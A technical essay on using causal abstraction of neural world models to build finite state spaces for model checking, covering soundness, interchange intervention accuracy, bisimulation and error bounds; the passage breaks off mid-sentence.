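# Causal abstraction of neural networks as a source of states for model checking

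## The proposal and the two fields it joins

Model checking is a method for proving that a system can never do something its designers have ruled out. A program called a model checker takes a description of the system as a set of states with transitions between them and searches every state the system could reach. Causal abstraction is a younger method from research on neural networks. It tests whether a simple description in terms of a few meaningful quantities matches the way a network computes. Researchers overwrite values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

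The proposal is to use causal abstraction to obtain the states that a model checker searches. It starts with a neural world model, a network trained to predict how an environment's state changes, usually given an action. Researchers look in the network for abstract variables, which are high-level quantities such as "distance to the obstacle is small" that summarise many activations (the numbers a network's units hold while it runs). They check by intervention that the network computes with those quantities. Then they build a small model whose states are the possible assignments of values to the abstract variables, and give it to the model checker. The small model is necessary because no model checker can search the network directly.

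### States, transitions and the model checker

A cart runs on a track with a wall at the end, and its gap to the wall is measured in whole metres as 3, 2, 1 or 0. The cart has two actions, "move", which shortens the gap by a metre, and "brake", which leaves it unchanged. The four gaps are the states, and the possible steps between them are the transitions. Together with a starting state, they make up a transition system. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, here that the gap never reaches 0. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, unlike a violation of a requirement such as "the cart eventually reaches the loading bay".

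A model checker tests the property by exhaustive search. It begins with the starting state, gap 3, and repeatedly adds every state one step from those already found, stopping when a round adds nothing new. If the cart's actions are unrestricted, the search reaches gap 0 in the third round, and the checker prints the route (move, move, move) as a counterexample. If the cart must always brake when the gap is 1, the search finds only gaps 3, 2 and 1, so the property holds. Because no transition leads out of this set, the proof covers runs of any length, including those a tester never tried.

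Environments that involve chance are usually described as Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state leads to a probability distribution over next states. Suppose the track is icy, and one time in ten the brakes fail at gap 1 and the cart slides into the wall. We now want to know the probability of a collision within a given number of steps, called the horizon. A cart that drives straight to gap 1 and then brakes takes two steps to get there and has a 10% chance of colliding on each step afterwards. Over a horizon of five steps, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the choice of actions is still open, a probabilistic model checker can compute the highest probability that any way of choosing them would produce.

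A neural world model also has states and transitions. Its state is a vector of activations, and running the network once with a given action produces the next vector or a distribution over next vectors. The large number of possible vectors makes model checking difficult.

### The number of states

Most model checking techniques deal with finite or countable state spaces (Abate, 2025, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*). Mathematically, a network's activations are real numbers, so its state space is uncountable, although computers store activations with finite precision. The natural first step is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state.

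Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10^d cells in d dimensions. Two dimensions give a hundred cells and six give a million, which is manageable. But a modest world model might carry 32 numbers from one step to the next, which gives 10^32 cells. A computer that examined a billion cells per second would need roughly 3 × 10^15 years to examine them all. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more dimensions in the same time.

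This is the problem of state-space explosion. One remedy is what Abate calls a formal abstraction, a smaller model with a proven relation to the original that gives a known bound on the error between them. The engineer tightens the requirement to allow for the error and runs an ordinary model checker such as PRISM or Storm on the smaller model. She can also write the error into the smaller model as ranges of possible transition probabilities, which makes it an interval Markov decision process. If the answer is too imprecise, she refines the abstraction and tries again. Abate acknowledges that this remedy also scales badly. The best current algorithms either take a long time to produce a small abstraction or quickly produce a large one that takes a lot of computation to analyse.

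Abstract variables would reduce the exponent in the number of states. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 abstract states, and twenty give about a million, which a model checker can handle. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of quantities that matter for the property, but with luck there are far fewer of these than activations. The scheme needs a state map, a function that takes the network's activations to an abstract state, and some reason to believe that the small model built on that map accurately describes the network.

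### Soundness, and why a false proof is worse than a failed one

A sound abstraction is a smaller model that allows every behaviour of the original, and possibly others. Whenever the original can step from a state x to a state x′, the smaller model must have a transition from the abstract state of x to the abstract state of x′. A pairing of states that meets this condition is called a simulation relation. If the starting states and bad states also correspond, a safety proof for the smaller model holds for the original, because any path the original could take to a bad state would also exist in the smaller model.

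An engineer can easily get this wrong without noticing. Suppose the cart's gap and speed now vary continuously, and she groups them into three abstract states: far (more than a metre from the wall), near, and collided. She records a thousand runs at low speed. In every run the cart passes through near before it touches the wall, so she draws transitions from far to near and from near to collided, but none from far to collided. She adds a rule that the cart brakes in near and that the brakes always hold. The model checker searches all three states and reports a proof. But a cart 1.2 metres from the wall that covers two metres per step goes from far to collided in one step, a transition missing from her model.

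If she had drawn that arrow as a precaution, the checker would have raised a false alarm, reporting a possible collision even for carts too slow ever to have one. She would then have to refine the states, probably by adding a variable for speed, which takes time and may lose her the project. The false proof does more harm because people act on it. They take out the backup brake or stop watching, which they would not have done without a proof.

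An upper bound on the probability of failure is sound if the true probability never exceeds it. A bound of 100% is always sound but useless. A coarse abstraction can likewise be sound and still give a bound too loose to justify any decision. This distinction is important in the argument over whether the approach is feasible.

### Interventions on a network that adds

None of this shows where to find good abstract variables inside a network. Causal abstraction offers a procedure for finding them, which starts from a structural causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a deterministic version, which consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each. A mechanism is a function that determines a variable's value from the values of the variables it depends on. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, so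 the variable takes the value the experimenter chose regardless of its usual causes, and everything downstream is computed using that value.

A neural network already satisfies this definition. Each unit is a variable, and the weights and activation functions supply the mechanisms. Experimenters can also read and overwrite every variable exactly, which they cannot do when studying the weather or the economy.

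Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method using a network that always correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network could compute the sum in several ways. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. This hypothesis is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, S, and it predicts that the activations at some location L in the network play the same causal role as S.

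The test is an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one input while replacing some of its internal values with those it had on another. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), whose sum is 15. In the small causal model, S is 9 on the source, so running the model on the base with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. For the network, we record the activations at L on the source, then run it on the base, replacing the activations at L with the recorded ones before the rest of the computation proceeds. If the network outputs 12, its output matches the causal model's on this swap. If it still outputs 6, replacing the activations at L had no effect on the output.

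One matching output is only weak evidence that L holds a + b. Suppose the network adds b and c first, and L holds b + c. The swap then puts 5 + 6 = 11 into a run where a is 1, and the output is again 12. This happens because each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them raises the sum by six. With a source of (4, 5, 9), the causal model still predicts 12, but a network with b + c at L would output 15. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require the two outputs to match for every choice of base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can try them all. If every pair matches, and a similar test succeeds for the location that carries c, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

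Realistic networks have far too many inputs for that, and they seldom match perfectly anyway, so researchers report a fraction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

IIA = (tested swaps with matching outputs) ÷ (all tested swaps)

A network that matches on 940 of 1,000 swaps has an IIA of 94%. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses this form of the measure, defining it as the proportion of matching input pairs in a dataset. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define IIA more generally as an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, and the experimenter has to choose that distribution.

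If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. In general, though, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* stresses that a network can have perfect behavioural accuracy and imperfect IIA. The difference can be large, as when the adder that holds b + c at L is tested against the hypothesis that L holds a + b. If the source is (a′, b′, c′), the network outputs a + b′ + c′ after the swap, while the hypothesis predicts a′ + b′ + c. The two are equal only when a′ − a = c′ − c. For digits drawn uniformly at random, this happens in 6.7% of cases, so the network's IIA is 6.7% even though it always adds correctly. The low score is appropriate because the hypothesis is wrong about how the network works.

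The choice of distribution can make an IIA score misleading, though. If the experimenter had drawn only pairs like the first one, in which all three digits rise by the same amount, the same wrong account would have scored 100%. The score depends on the network, the proposed location for each variable and the way swaps are sampled.

An easier way to look for variables in a network is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the quantity of interest from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues object that a probe detects only correlation. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no causal effect on the output. This would be a serious defect for model checking, which relies on the transitions between states. If the state map reads "distance to the obstacle is small" from a copy of that information that has no effect on the network's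 next prediction, the abstract states may label the present moment correctly but be unreliable for predicting the next one.

Moving from the adder to an actual world model adds two complications. First, a quantity usually lies along a direction across many units rather than in a single one, so the experimenter needs an alignment map, a transformation, fitted or chosen by hand, that specifies where in the activations each abstract variable is stored. Second, the output that has to match is a prediction about the environment. A typical test would take the activations for "distance is small" from a scene with a nearby obstacle, put them into a run on a scene with a distant one, and check whether the predicted next state changes as it would in the small model.

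### Where the proposal comes from

The demand for proofs about world models comes from a programme in AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the failures that matter and conditions of use drift from test conditions. If a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers who get used to the car may begin to drive more aggressively around it.

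Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It may cover more than safety properties in the strict sense above, because they use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind. A verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either a proof that it always does or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not.

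The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, just above having no explicit world model. Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that have been fully audited by human experts. Level 4 consists of models that have been formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. They also note that a more abstract state space can make verification more tractable but may make predictions less accurate.

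A raw neural world model belongs at Level 1. Extracting abstract variables from it could make it searchable, and perhaps easier to audit, but would not raise it to Level 4. Even a sound abstraction can only guarantee properties of the network, and the network may still be wrong about the world.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This last argument has some force, but it only addresses accuracy, and a model accurate enough for planning may still be far too large for a proof.

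Dalrymple met the same difficulty in an online exchange about his own version of the plan. A critic doubted that model checking was feasible even in principle, given the size of the state and action spaces. The critic observed that existing tools build up a Markov chain by querying the network one state at a time. Either the tool runs until the computing budget is gone and the proof misses some combinations of state and action, or somebody coarse-grains the space and the result depends on the quality of the coarse-graining.

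Dalrymple accepted much of this. He agreed that verifying real systems means reducing uncountable state spaces to finite ones, expected the reductions to be mostly or entirely learned, and agreed that tighter bounds take more computing time. He disagreed about soundness, arguing that a bound can be guaranteed sound with respect to an uncountable model in finite time. In his view, if the bound is too loose, the AI system is not released and the project fails safely. He did not expect existing model checkers to scale well. He thought the search for proofs would need help from powerful AI and could not rely on one monolithic coarse-graining, and that the hard problem was finding a good framework for assembling world models from parts.

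He seems right that a coarse-graining can still be sound, but learning it from data does not guarantee that. The engineer with the three-state cart had, in effect, learned hers from data. Someone still has to show that no transition is missing, which a good fit to a thousand runs does not do.

The British public research agency ARIA has backed the plan since mid-2024 as a programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. By mid-2026 he had become the programme's technical adviser, with Nora Ammann as director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed cybersecurity as the focus of its applied work. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded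 AI*, Ammann writes that systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large for techniques designed around hand-written programs. She hopes to use neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies the desired property and which are much easier to check than to find.

Certificates are a rival to the proposal. As Abate explains, they avoid constructing a finite abstraction, and so may escape the state explosion that comes with one. A finite model still has the advantage that a person can read its states and argue about whether they are the right ones. This advantage depends on the states meaning something, and on knowing that the network's predictions depend on them. Interchange interventions can provide evidence of both, but that evidence is a success rate over sampled swaps, and a single missing transition is enough to invalidate a safety proof. The question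 is whether variables validated by intervention can serve as the states.

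## When a causal abstraction is also a sound abstraction

Causal abstraction and sound abstraction both relate a small model to a large one through a state map, so we can compare them formula by formula. Let x be the vector of activations that a neural world model carries from one step to the next, and let f be the function that takes x to the next vector, f(x). The state map τ takes x to an abstract state, τ(x). For now, we assume that the action is fixed and the network is deterministic.

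### The two conditions

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues state the causal condition as an equation. In slightly simplified notation it is

τ(Solve(N after i)) = Solve(H after ω(i))

N is the network, H is the small high-level model, and i is an intervention on the network, which ω translates into an intervention on H. Solve collects every setting of a model's variables that satisfies the model's equations. A feedforward network has only one such setting for each input. The condition means that intervening in the network and then mapping the result to the high level gives the same answer as mapping to the high level first and then intervening there. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) interprets the condition the same way. The condition must hold for every intervention that ω translates.

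In a world model, the intervention that matters most overwrites the state. If we set the activations to x, the network's next state is f(x), which maps to τ(f(x)). The corresponding intervention sets the small model's state to τ(x). If g is the small model's own one-step map, its next state is g(τ(x)). The condition then becomes a one-step equation:

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x)) for every x

A model checker does not need a step map like g. It works with a set T(s) of abstract states that may follow s. The usual way to build this set is existential abstraction, which puts s′ into T(s) if there exists even one x with τ(x) = s and τ(f(x)) = s′. The small model is sound if

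τ(f(x)) ∈ T(τ(x)) for every x

In words, every step the network can take has a matching step in the small model. T(s) may also contain states that never follow s in the network, which makes the model less precise but still sound. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) similarly treats abstract programs as functions from an input state to a set of output states, where the choice among outputs represents the information lost in abstraction.

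A simulation relation expresses the same idea but allows each x to have more than one abstract state. If the relation pairs x with s, and the network steps from x to x′, then the small model must be able to step from s to some s′ that the relation pairs with x′. Pairing each x only with τ(x) gives the formula above.

The causal equation has an equals sign where the soundness condition has ∈. An example that Geiger and colleagues use to make a different point shows the effect of this difference. In the low-level model, a variable X can be 0 or 1 and is in fact 0, so Y = X + 2 is 2. The high-level model merges the two values of X, so its equations allow Y to be 2 or 3. Geiger and colleagues conclude that this is not a valid causal abstraction, because the high-level model has two solutions and the low-level model has one. A model checker could still use the high-level model safely, because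 the true outcome is among those it allows.

They also describe abstract interpretation, a long-established method of program analysis, as a special case of their framework. That seems only partly right. According to *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025), program analysts commonly use abstract steps that are correct but incomplete, so they can include outcomes the program never has. The causal equation describes only the complete case, in which the analysis cannot raise a false alarm about any property the abstract states can express.

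### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the causal equation in 2017 under the name *exact transformation*, applying it to probabilistic causal models and a given set of allowed interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) develops a series of stricter definitions. *Uniform transformation* applies to deterministic models and prevents a well-chosen probability distribution from hiding a difference between the two levels. *Abstraction* derives the interventions of interest from the state map, and *strong abstraction* considers all potential interventions, not just the allowed ones.

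Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, according to Lorenz and Tull (2026), who illustrate it with 99 people voting on a petition. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, one for the total, and two for the advertisements that the campaign may run. The high-level model keeps only the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters, and whether the petition passes, which takes at least 50 yes votes. More than 500 million patterns of individual votes give a count of 20 in one group. An experimenter who wants to set the count to 20 can use any of them, because they all have the same effect on the result.

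For many coarse variables, the effect of an intervention depends on how it is carried out at the low level. The state map usually sends many low-level states to one high-level state, so one high-level intervention can have several low-level versions, as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which the versions have different effects. X₁ influences Y₁, Y₂ influences X₂, and the coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Raising the average X through X₁ changes the average Y, but raising it through X₂ does not. Even the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available.

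Geiger and colleagues divide a network's activations into non-overlapping cells, one for each abstract variable plus one for activations the small model ignores. A function for each variable converts the activations in its cell into a value. These functions determine τ and ω, so the experimenter cannot choose which interventions count after seeing the results. If a quantity is spread across many units, the theory also allows an invertible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, before dividing the activations. A match is weaker evidence, though, when the experimenter can choose from a very flexible family of such changes. The small model is a constructive abstraction if the causal equation holds for every intervention on the cells that ω translates. Geiger and colleagues also define approximate versions, which measure how far the two sides of the equation differ.

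### Where the conditions coincide

If the one-step equation holds for every x, and every abstract state stands for at least one x, then existential abstraction puts only g(s) into T(s), and the small model is sound. It is also as precise as its states allow, because every x in s takes the model's single step out of s.

The converse is also true. If existential abstraction gives every abstract state exactly one successor, these successors define a function g that satisfies the one-step equation. An engineer can therefore recognise an exact abstraction from the complete diagram, because exactly one arrow leaves each state, or one for each action if the network takes actions.

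This requirement is older than causal abstraction and has several names. Computer scientists call a grouping of states a bisimulation if states in the same group look alike and lead to the same groups. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of grouping states of a room by where the dirty dishes are and how dirty they are, ignoring the wallpaper. For Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state, the corresponding property is strong lumpability. *Software in the natural world* (2024) defines it as the requirement that, for every distribution of starting states, the grouped process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities. If it holds, knowing the exact state does not improve predictions about the groups.

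With actions and rewards, the counterpart is a homomorphism of Markov decision processes. In this case the small model's probability of moving to an abstract state u must satisfy

P(u | τ(x), a) = the sum of P(x′ | x, a) over all x′ with τ(x′) = u

for every x and every action a. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives a slightly more general version, which also allows the small model to rename the actions, and it requires the rewards to match. For a safety check, the labels "safe" and "unsafe" take the place of rewards.

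Apart from the remark about abstract interpretation, searches on bisimulation, lumpability and homomorphisms found no paper that proves how these conditions relate to causal abstraction. The comparison here therefore relies only on the definitions. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) comes fairly close, with a "bisimulation under intervention" for models of systems, but it compares one system model with another, whereas the open question here is about a network and a summary of its activations.

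### States that interchange tests miss

Nobody can try every possible value of a cell in a large network, and most values would never occur in practice. Lorenz and Tull therefore define a weaker condition, interchange abstraction. It requires the causal equation to hold only when the values written into each cell are values the network computed on some input. Different cells can take their values from different inputs, so the resulting state may be one that no single run produces. Interchange interventions test this weaker condition, so even 100% IIA over every possible set of inputs would not establish constructive abstraction.

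A world model can pass such a test and still be wrong on its second step. Suppose a network encodes a picture of the cart in two units, u and v, which both hold the gap to the wall in metres. When the cart moves, the network computes the next values as

u′ = v − 1 and v′ = v − 2

except that neither value can go below 0. The hypothesis is that the two units together store the gap, that u gives its value, and that a move shortens it by one. An experimenter tests this by copying both units from a run on one picture into a run on another. Because u equals v in every picture, the next gap is always one less than the gap in the source picture (or 0 if the cart is already at the wall), exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The IIA is 100% over all pairs of pictures.

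When the network runs on its own predictions from a gap of 3, the two units go from (3, 3) to (2, 1) and then to (0, 0), so the network predicts a collision after two steps. The small model predicts a gap of 1 at that point, so a model checker run on it would prove that no collision occurs within two steps. The experiment's swaps never included the state (2, 1) because no picture produces it. Constructive abstraction must also hold at (2, 1), and it fails there.

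Testing two-step predictions would expose the fault in this network, but another network might go wrong on the third step or the hundredth. If the one-step equation holds for every state, including those that the network reaches only by running on its own output, then the number of steps no longer matters:

τ(f(f(x))) = g(τ(f(x))) = g(g(τ(x)))

and so on for any horizon. Lorenz and Tull define a form of constructive abstraction that works in this piecewise way. Each mechanism of the high-level model must match a corresponding part of the low-level model, in addition to the match between their responses to interventions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) likewise requires high-level mechanisms to be compatible with those of the low-level clusters. If we treat one step of a world model as such a mechanism, matching steps join into matching runs.

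In another respect, interchange tests are stricter than a safety proof needs. Suppose one cell stores the cart's gap and another its speed. A swap might combine a gap of 10 centimetres with a speed of 30 metres per second, even though the network never produces them together. If the small model gives the wrong answer for this combination, the IIA falls, but the safety proof is unaffected because soundness matters only for states that the network can reach. A low IIA therefore does not rule out a sound abstraction.

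### A rule that is right 90% of the time

The two conditions can also give different results when an experimenter tests the right states but tolerates a few mismatches. For example, a world model's state might be a single number h, where 0 ≤ h < 1. At each step, h falls by 0.1 if it is at least 0.5 and otherwise stays the same. The state is "near" if h is below 0.5 and "far" otherwise.

A deterministic small model with these two states must give each state one successor. The natural choice is "far stays far, near stays near". If we draw h uniformly at random, this rule is right 90% of the time and fails only when 0.5 ≤ h < 0.6. Among "far" states, it is right 80% of the time. Because h is the network's entire state, an interchange intervention replaces h with the source's value, so the IIA with uniformly drawn sources is also 90%.

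But the rule is wrong about every run that starts in "far". Such a run begins with h below 1, so it reaches "near" within five steps. A model checker using the rule would report that the run never reaches "near". Making the steps smaller raises the score but leaves the model checker's result wrong. If h fell by only 0.001 at a time, the rule would be right on 99.9% of draws, and every run would still reach "near" within 500 steps.

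Existential abstraction gives "far" two successors, because a state with h = 0.7 stays in "far" and one with h = 0.55 moves to "near". The only successor of "near" is "near" itself. If "near" is dangerous, the model checker now correctly warns that the system can reach it. If "near" is the goal, the sound model is less useful. Every run of the network eventually reaches "near", but the model checker cannot prove this because the model also allows a run that stays in "far" forever. Proofs that something eventually happens carry over from a sound model to the network, as safety proofs do, but they must hold on every path through the model, including paths that no run of the network follows.

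The example also has the same ambiguity as the averages of X and Y. "Set the state to far" could mean setting h to 0.55, which makes the next state "near", or setting it to 0.95, which makes the next state "far". No deterministic rule for these two states is correct for both values. Splitting "far" into five bands, each 0.1 wide, removes the ambiguity, because every value in a band then moves to the band below, and every value in the lowest band moves to "near". With these six states, the one-step equation holds for every h, and the model checker can prove that every run reaches "near" within five steps.

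### Probabilities do not repair the rule

Keeping the two states and replacing the unreliable rule with a probability can still give wrong answers. A fifth of the "far" states move to "near" in one step, so the resulting Markov chain moves from "far" to "near" with probability 0.2 at each step. After five steps, the chain gives a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, that a run has reached "near", while the true probability is 100%.

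| Steps taken | Runs that have reached "near" | Markov chain's estimate | Upper bound from the sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 49% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% | 100% |

These figures assume that h starts at a uniformly random point in "far". The chain is exactly right on the first step. After that, the runs still in "far" occupy only the range from 0.5 to 0.9, so a quarter of them leave on the second step. The share that leaves then rises to a third, a half, and finally all of them, while the chain keeps using a fifth. The chain was right on the first step because the starting distribution was uniform, and Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation is meant to exclude this kind of coincidence.

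In Markov chain terms, the grouping into "near" and "far" is only weakly lumpable, which *Software in the natural world* defines as the grouped process being a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. If every run starts with h between 0.5 and 0.6, "far goes to near" is always right, but this doesn't help someone who cannot control where the runs start.

In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in models with finitely many states. They compare three ways of giving transitions to a group of states. Suppose one state in a group of two moves to s with probability 0.1 and the other never does. Averaging gives the group a probability of 0.05. An interval Markov decision process keeps the whole range from 0 to 0.1. The third method treats the model as a game in which an opponent chooses which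 state in the group the system is in.

The interval and game methods provably always give a range that contains the true value, but averaging has no such guarantee. In one counterexample, the highest probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Averaging over one grouping of the states lowers it to 0.5, and averaging over another raises it to 1. The theorem concerns runs with no limit on their length, but in the table averaging also fails at a fixed horizon.

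If we apply their definitions to the five bands that make up "far", averaging produces the chain with probability 0.2, and the interval method gives a range from 0 to 1. That interval is sound but gives the engineer no information. A narrower one would require grouping the bands differently.

The groups that Schmidt and colleagues build are "causal" in a different sense from the one used for networks. They look for the smallest sets of conditions on the state variables that guarantee a good or bad outcome, and do not intervene on a network's activations. In a model of an electric taxi, one such set is that the taxi is at the charging station and its battery level is at least 1. Their results are still encouraging. The simplest version of the method kept fewer than 20% of the original states on 13 of 14 benchmarks, and the game method often gave a range of zero width.

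But they had to solve the full model first to find the conditions, which is impossible when the model is too large to search. They suggest finding the conditions on a small version of a problem and applying them to a larger one. When they tried this, the larger models shrank to less than 20% of their size, but the policies computed from the reduced models were often worse, and a few were as bad as possible. Something similar could well happen to abstract variables that an experimenter finds in a small world model and applies to a large one.

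### Unsafe states that the variables cannot express

Even an exact abstraction can be useless for a particular safety property. Suppose states with h below 0.45 are unsafe. A run that starts at 0.53 stops at 0.43, which is unsafe, and one that starts at 0.57 stops at 0.47, which is safe. The six-state model sends both to "near" in one step. Its transitions are exact, but "near" contains both safe and unsafe values.

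The engineer can mark all of "near" as unsafe, which is sound but raises a false alarm about the run that stops at 0.47. If she marks it as safe, she gets a false proof. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each group to contain either only target states or none. To do the same here, she would have to split "near" at 0.45. The lowest band of "far" would then lead to both halves, so she would have to split that band at 0.55, then the next at 0.65, and so on up the range. Adding the one boundary at 0.45 would therefore increase the exact model from six states to twelve.

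Interchange interventions do not detect this problem. They compare the network's output with the high-level model's output at the high-level model's level of detail, so a hypothesis about "near" and "far" can score 100% without including the value 0.45. Whoever chooses the abstract variables has to start from the safety property and include every distinction on which it depends. The network may not represent some of these distinctions in any convenient form.

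### Drawing the arrows

An abstraction can be sound even if its variables have no causal role. A model with a single state and an arrow from that state to itself allows every run of every network. More generally, any state map gives a sound abstraction if the engineer draws an arrow between every pair of states. A state map that reads an inert copy of the distance to an obstacle can also be made sound by adding arrows, though it will probably need many.

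Causal abstraction can make the abstract model more precise. If the one-step equation holds throughout an abstract state, that state needs only one arrow for each action, and the model checker reports few false alarms. Interchange interventions are therefore a reasonable way to look for promising variables, and a mismatch can suggest where to split a state. However, interventions are a poor basis for deciding which arrows to leave out, because a single untested x can require an additional arrow.

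To justify leaving out an arrow from s, the engineer needs to know every value of τ(f(x)) for x in s. In the near/far example, this takes one line of arithmetic. Subtracting 0.1 from the range 0.5 to 1 gives 0.4 to 0.9, which overlaps both "near" and "far", so she must draw both arrows. In a trained network, s may be an irregular region in a space of thousands of dimensions, and f may be many layers of arithmetic. She would have to bound the output of f over the entire region, including the parts that no experiment has tested.

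## What a fidelity score implies for a safety bound

Bounding a network's output over a whole region is hard, so an engineer may want to use a measured error rate instead. Suppose her small model has an IIA of 99%. She would like to prove a property of the small model, then add an allowance for the missing 1% to get a bound that holds for the network. The size of the allowance depends on what the 1% is averaged over and how many steps the guarantee has to cover.

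### Average error and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the equation for exact abstraction and measure how far apart its two sides are. For an input u and an intervention i on the low-level model, let δ(u, i) be the distance between the high-level state that actually results and the one the high-level model predicts. Slightly simplified, three of their definitions of overall error are:

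worst-case error = the maximum of δ(u, i) over all u and i

expected error = the maximum over i of the average of δ(u, i) over u

chance of a serious error = the maximum over i of the probability that δ(u, i) is at least β

The researcher chooses the distance and the threshold β. A fourth definition also averages over the different low-level interventions that could carry out the same high-level one. IIA averages over everything, including the high-level interventions the experimenter tries.

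The choice between average and worst-case error matters a great deal for the near/far rule that was right 90% of the time. If we count a wrong abstract state as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the rule's average error is 0.1 and its worst-case error is 1.

Beckers and colleagues allow averages because, they write, the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare cases. Somebody who sets a room to 70°F, for example, does not consider the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. Leaving out such cases is sensible for a climate model or the ideal gas law, but they are often the accidents that a safety proof has to rule out.

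### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the small model and the network disagree on 1% of steps, and the property must hold for 100 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the two agree on all 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

If errors at different steps are not independent, a 1% error rate at each of 100 steps is compatible with anything from 0% to 99% of runs being right throughout. Suppose each of 100 runs has exactly one wrong step, the first run at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. Then no run is right throughout. If instead one run is wrong at every step and the other 99 are never wrong, 99% of runs are right throughout. The union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of the steps, doesn't require independence, but here it only shows that the chance of some error is at most 100 × 1% = 100%, which is true of any probability.

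A stronger assumption brings the 0.37 back. If the chance of an error is at most 1% in every state, whatever happened earlier, then at least 99% of the runs that have agreed so far will agree on the next step too. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a general result of this kind for Markov chains. Their condition, approximate bisimulation, uses a symmetric relation R that pairs only states with the same labels, such as "safe". For any paired states s₁ and s₂ and any set T of states, it requires

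P(s₂ moves into R(T)) ≥ P(s₁ moves into T) − ε

where R(T) contains every state that R pairs with a member of T. In words, s₂ can match whatever s₁ does in one step, except for a probability of at most ε. It follows that the probability of any event that can be read off the labels over k steps differs between s₁ and s₂ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is never more than kε

With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is 0.63. No smaller bound holds in general, because if one state never leads to harm and another leads to harm with probability ε at every step, their probabilities of harm within k steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The horizon has to be finite because this difference approaches 1 as k grows, however small ε is. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) studies this sensitivity to small differences and gives an example where a tiny change in the transition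 probabilities moves the distance between two states from 0 to 1.

Bian and Abate test their bound on a toy weather model, in which the chance of rain depends on the previous day's rain and on humidity, a number between 0 and 1. They divide humidity into 1,000 bands and estimate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The small model gives 0.365437, with a stated margin of 0.003, although their theorem about the number of bands seems to justify only a margin of 0.006. The exact answer is 0.365845, well within either margin.

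Small changes to the condition can destroy the guarantee. A weaker version in the literature checks only those sets T that contain every state paired with one of their members. This version fails, for example, on a chain of 101 states where the probability of harm on the next step rises from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01. R pairs neighbouring states because they differ by only 0.01, so every set that is checked contains either the whole chain or none of it. If one state always moves to the bottom of the chain and another always moves to the top, both enter the chain with certainty, so they count as equivalent under the weaker condition. But the probability of harm in two steps is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second. An abstract state that merges many slightly different activation vectors could hide the same problem.

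Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward, has its own version of the result, called the simulation lemma. It compares the value of a policy in two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. The value is the expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known exactly, and the approximate model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability in every state. In this case, the original lemma limits the error in value to

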